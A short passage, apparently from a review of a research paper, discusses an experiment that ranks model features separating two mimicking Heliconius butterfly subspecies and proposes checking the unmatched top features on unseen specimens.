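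Their experiment on *Heliconius* butterflies comes closer to real discovery. Some subspecies look very similar because they mimic each other. Beattie and colleagues ranked the features by how well each separated two subspecies, using only the subspecies names, and the top features included markings experts already use to tell them apart. They describe the search for unknown traits as future work. To take that step, they could publish the highest-ranked features that match no recorded marking, and biologists could check them on specimens the model has never seen.
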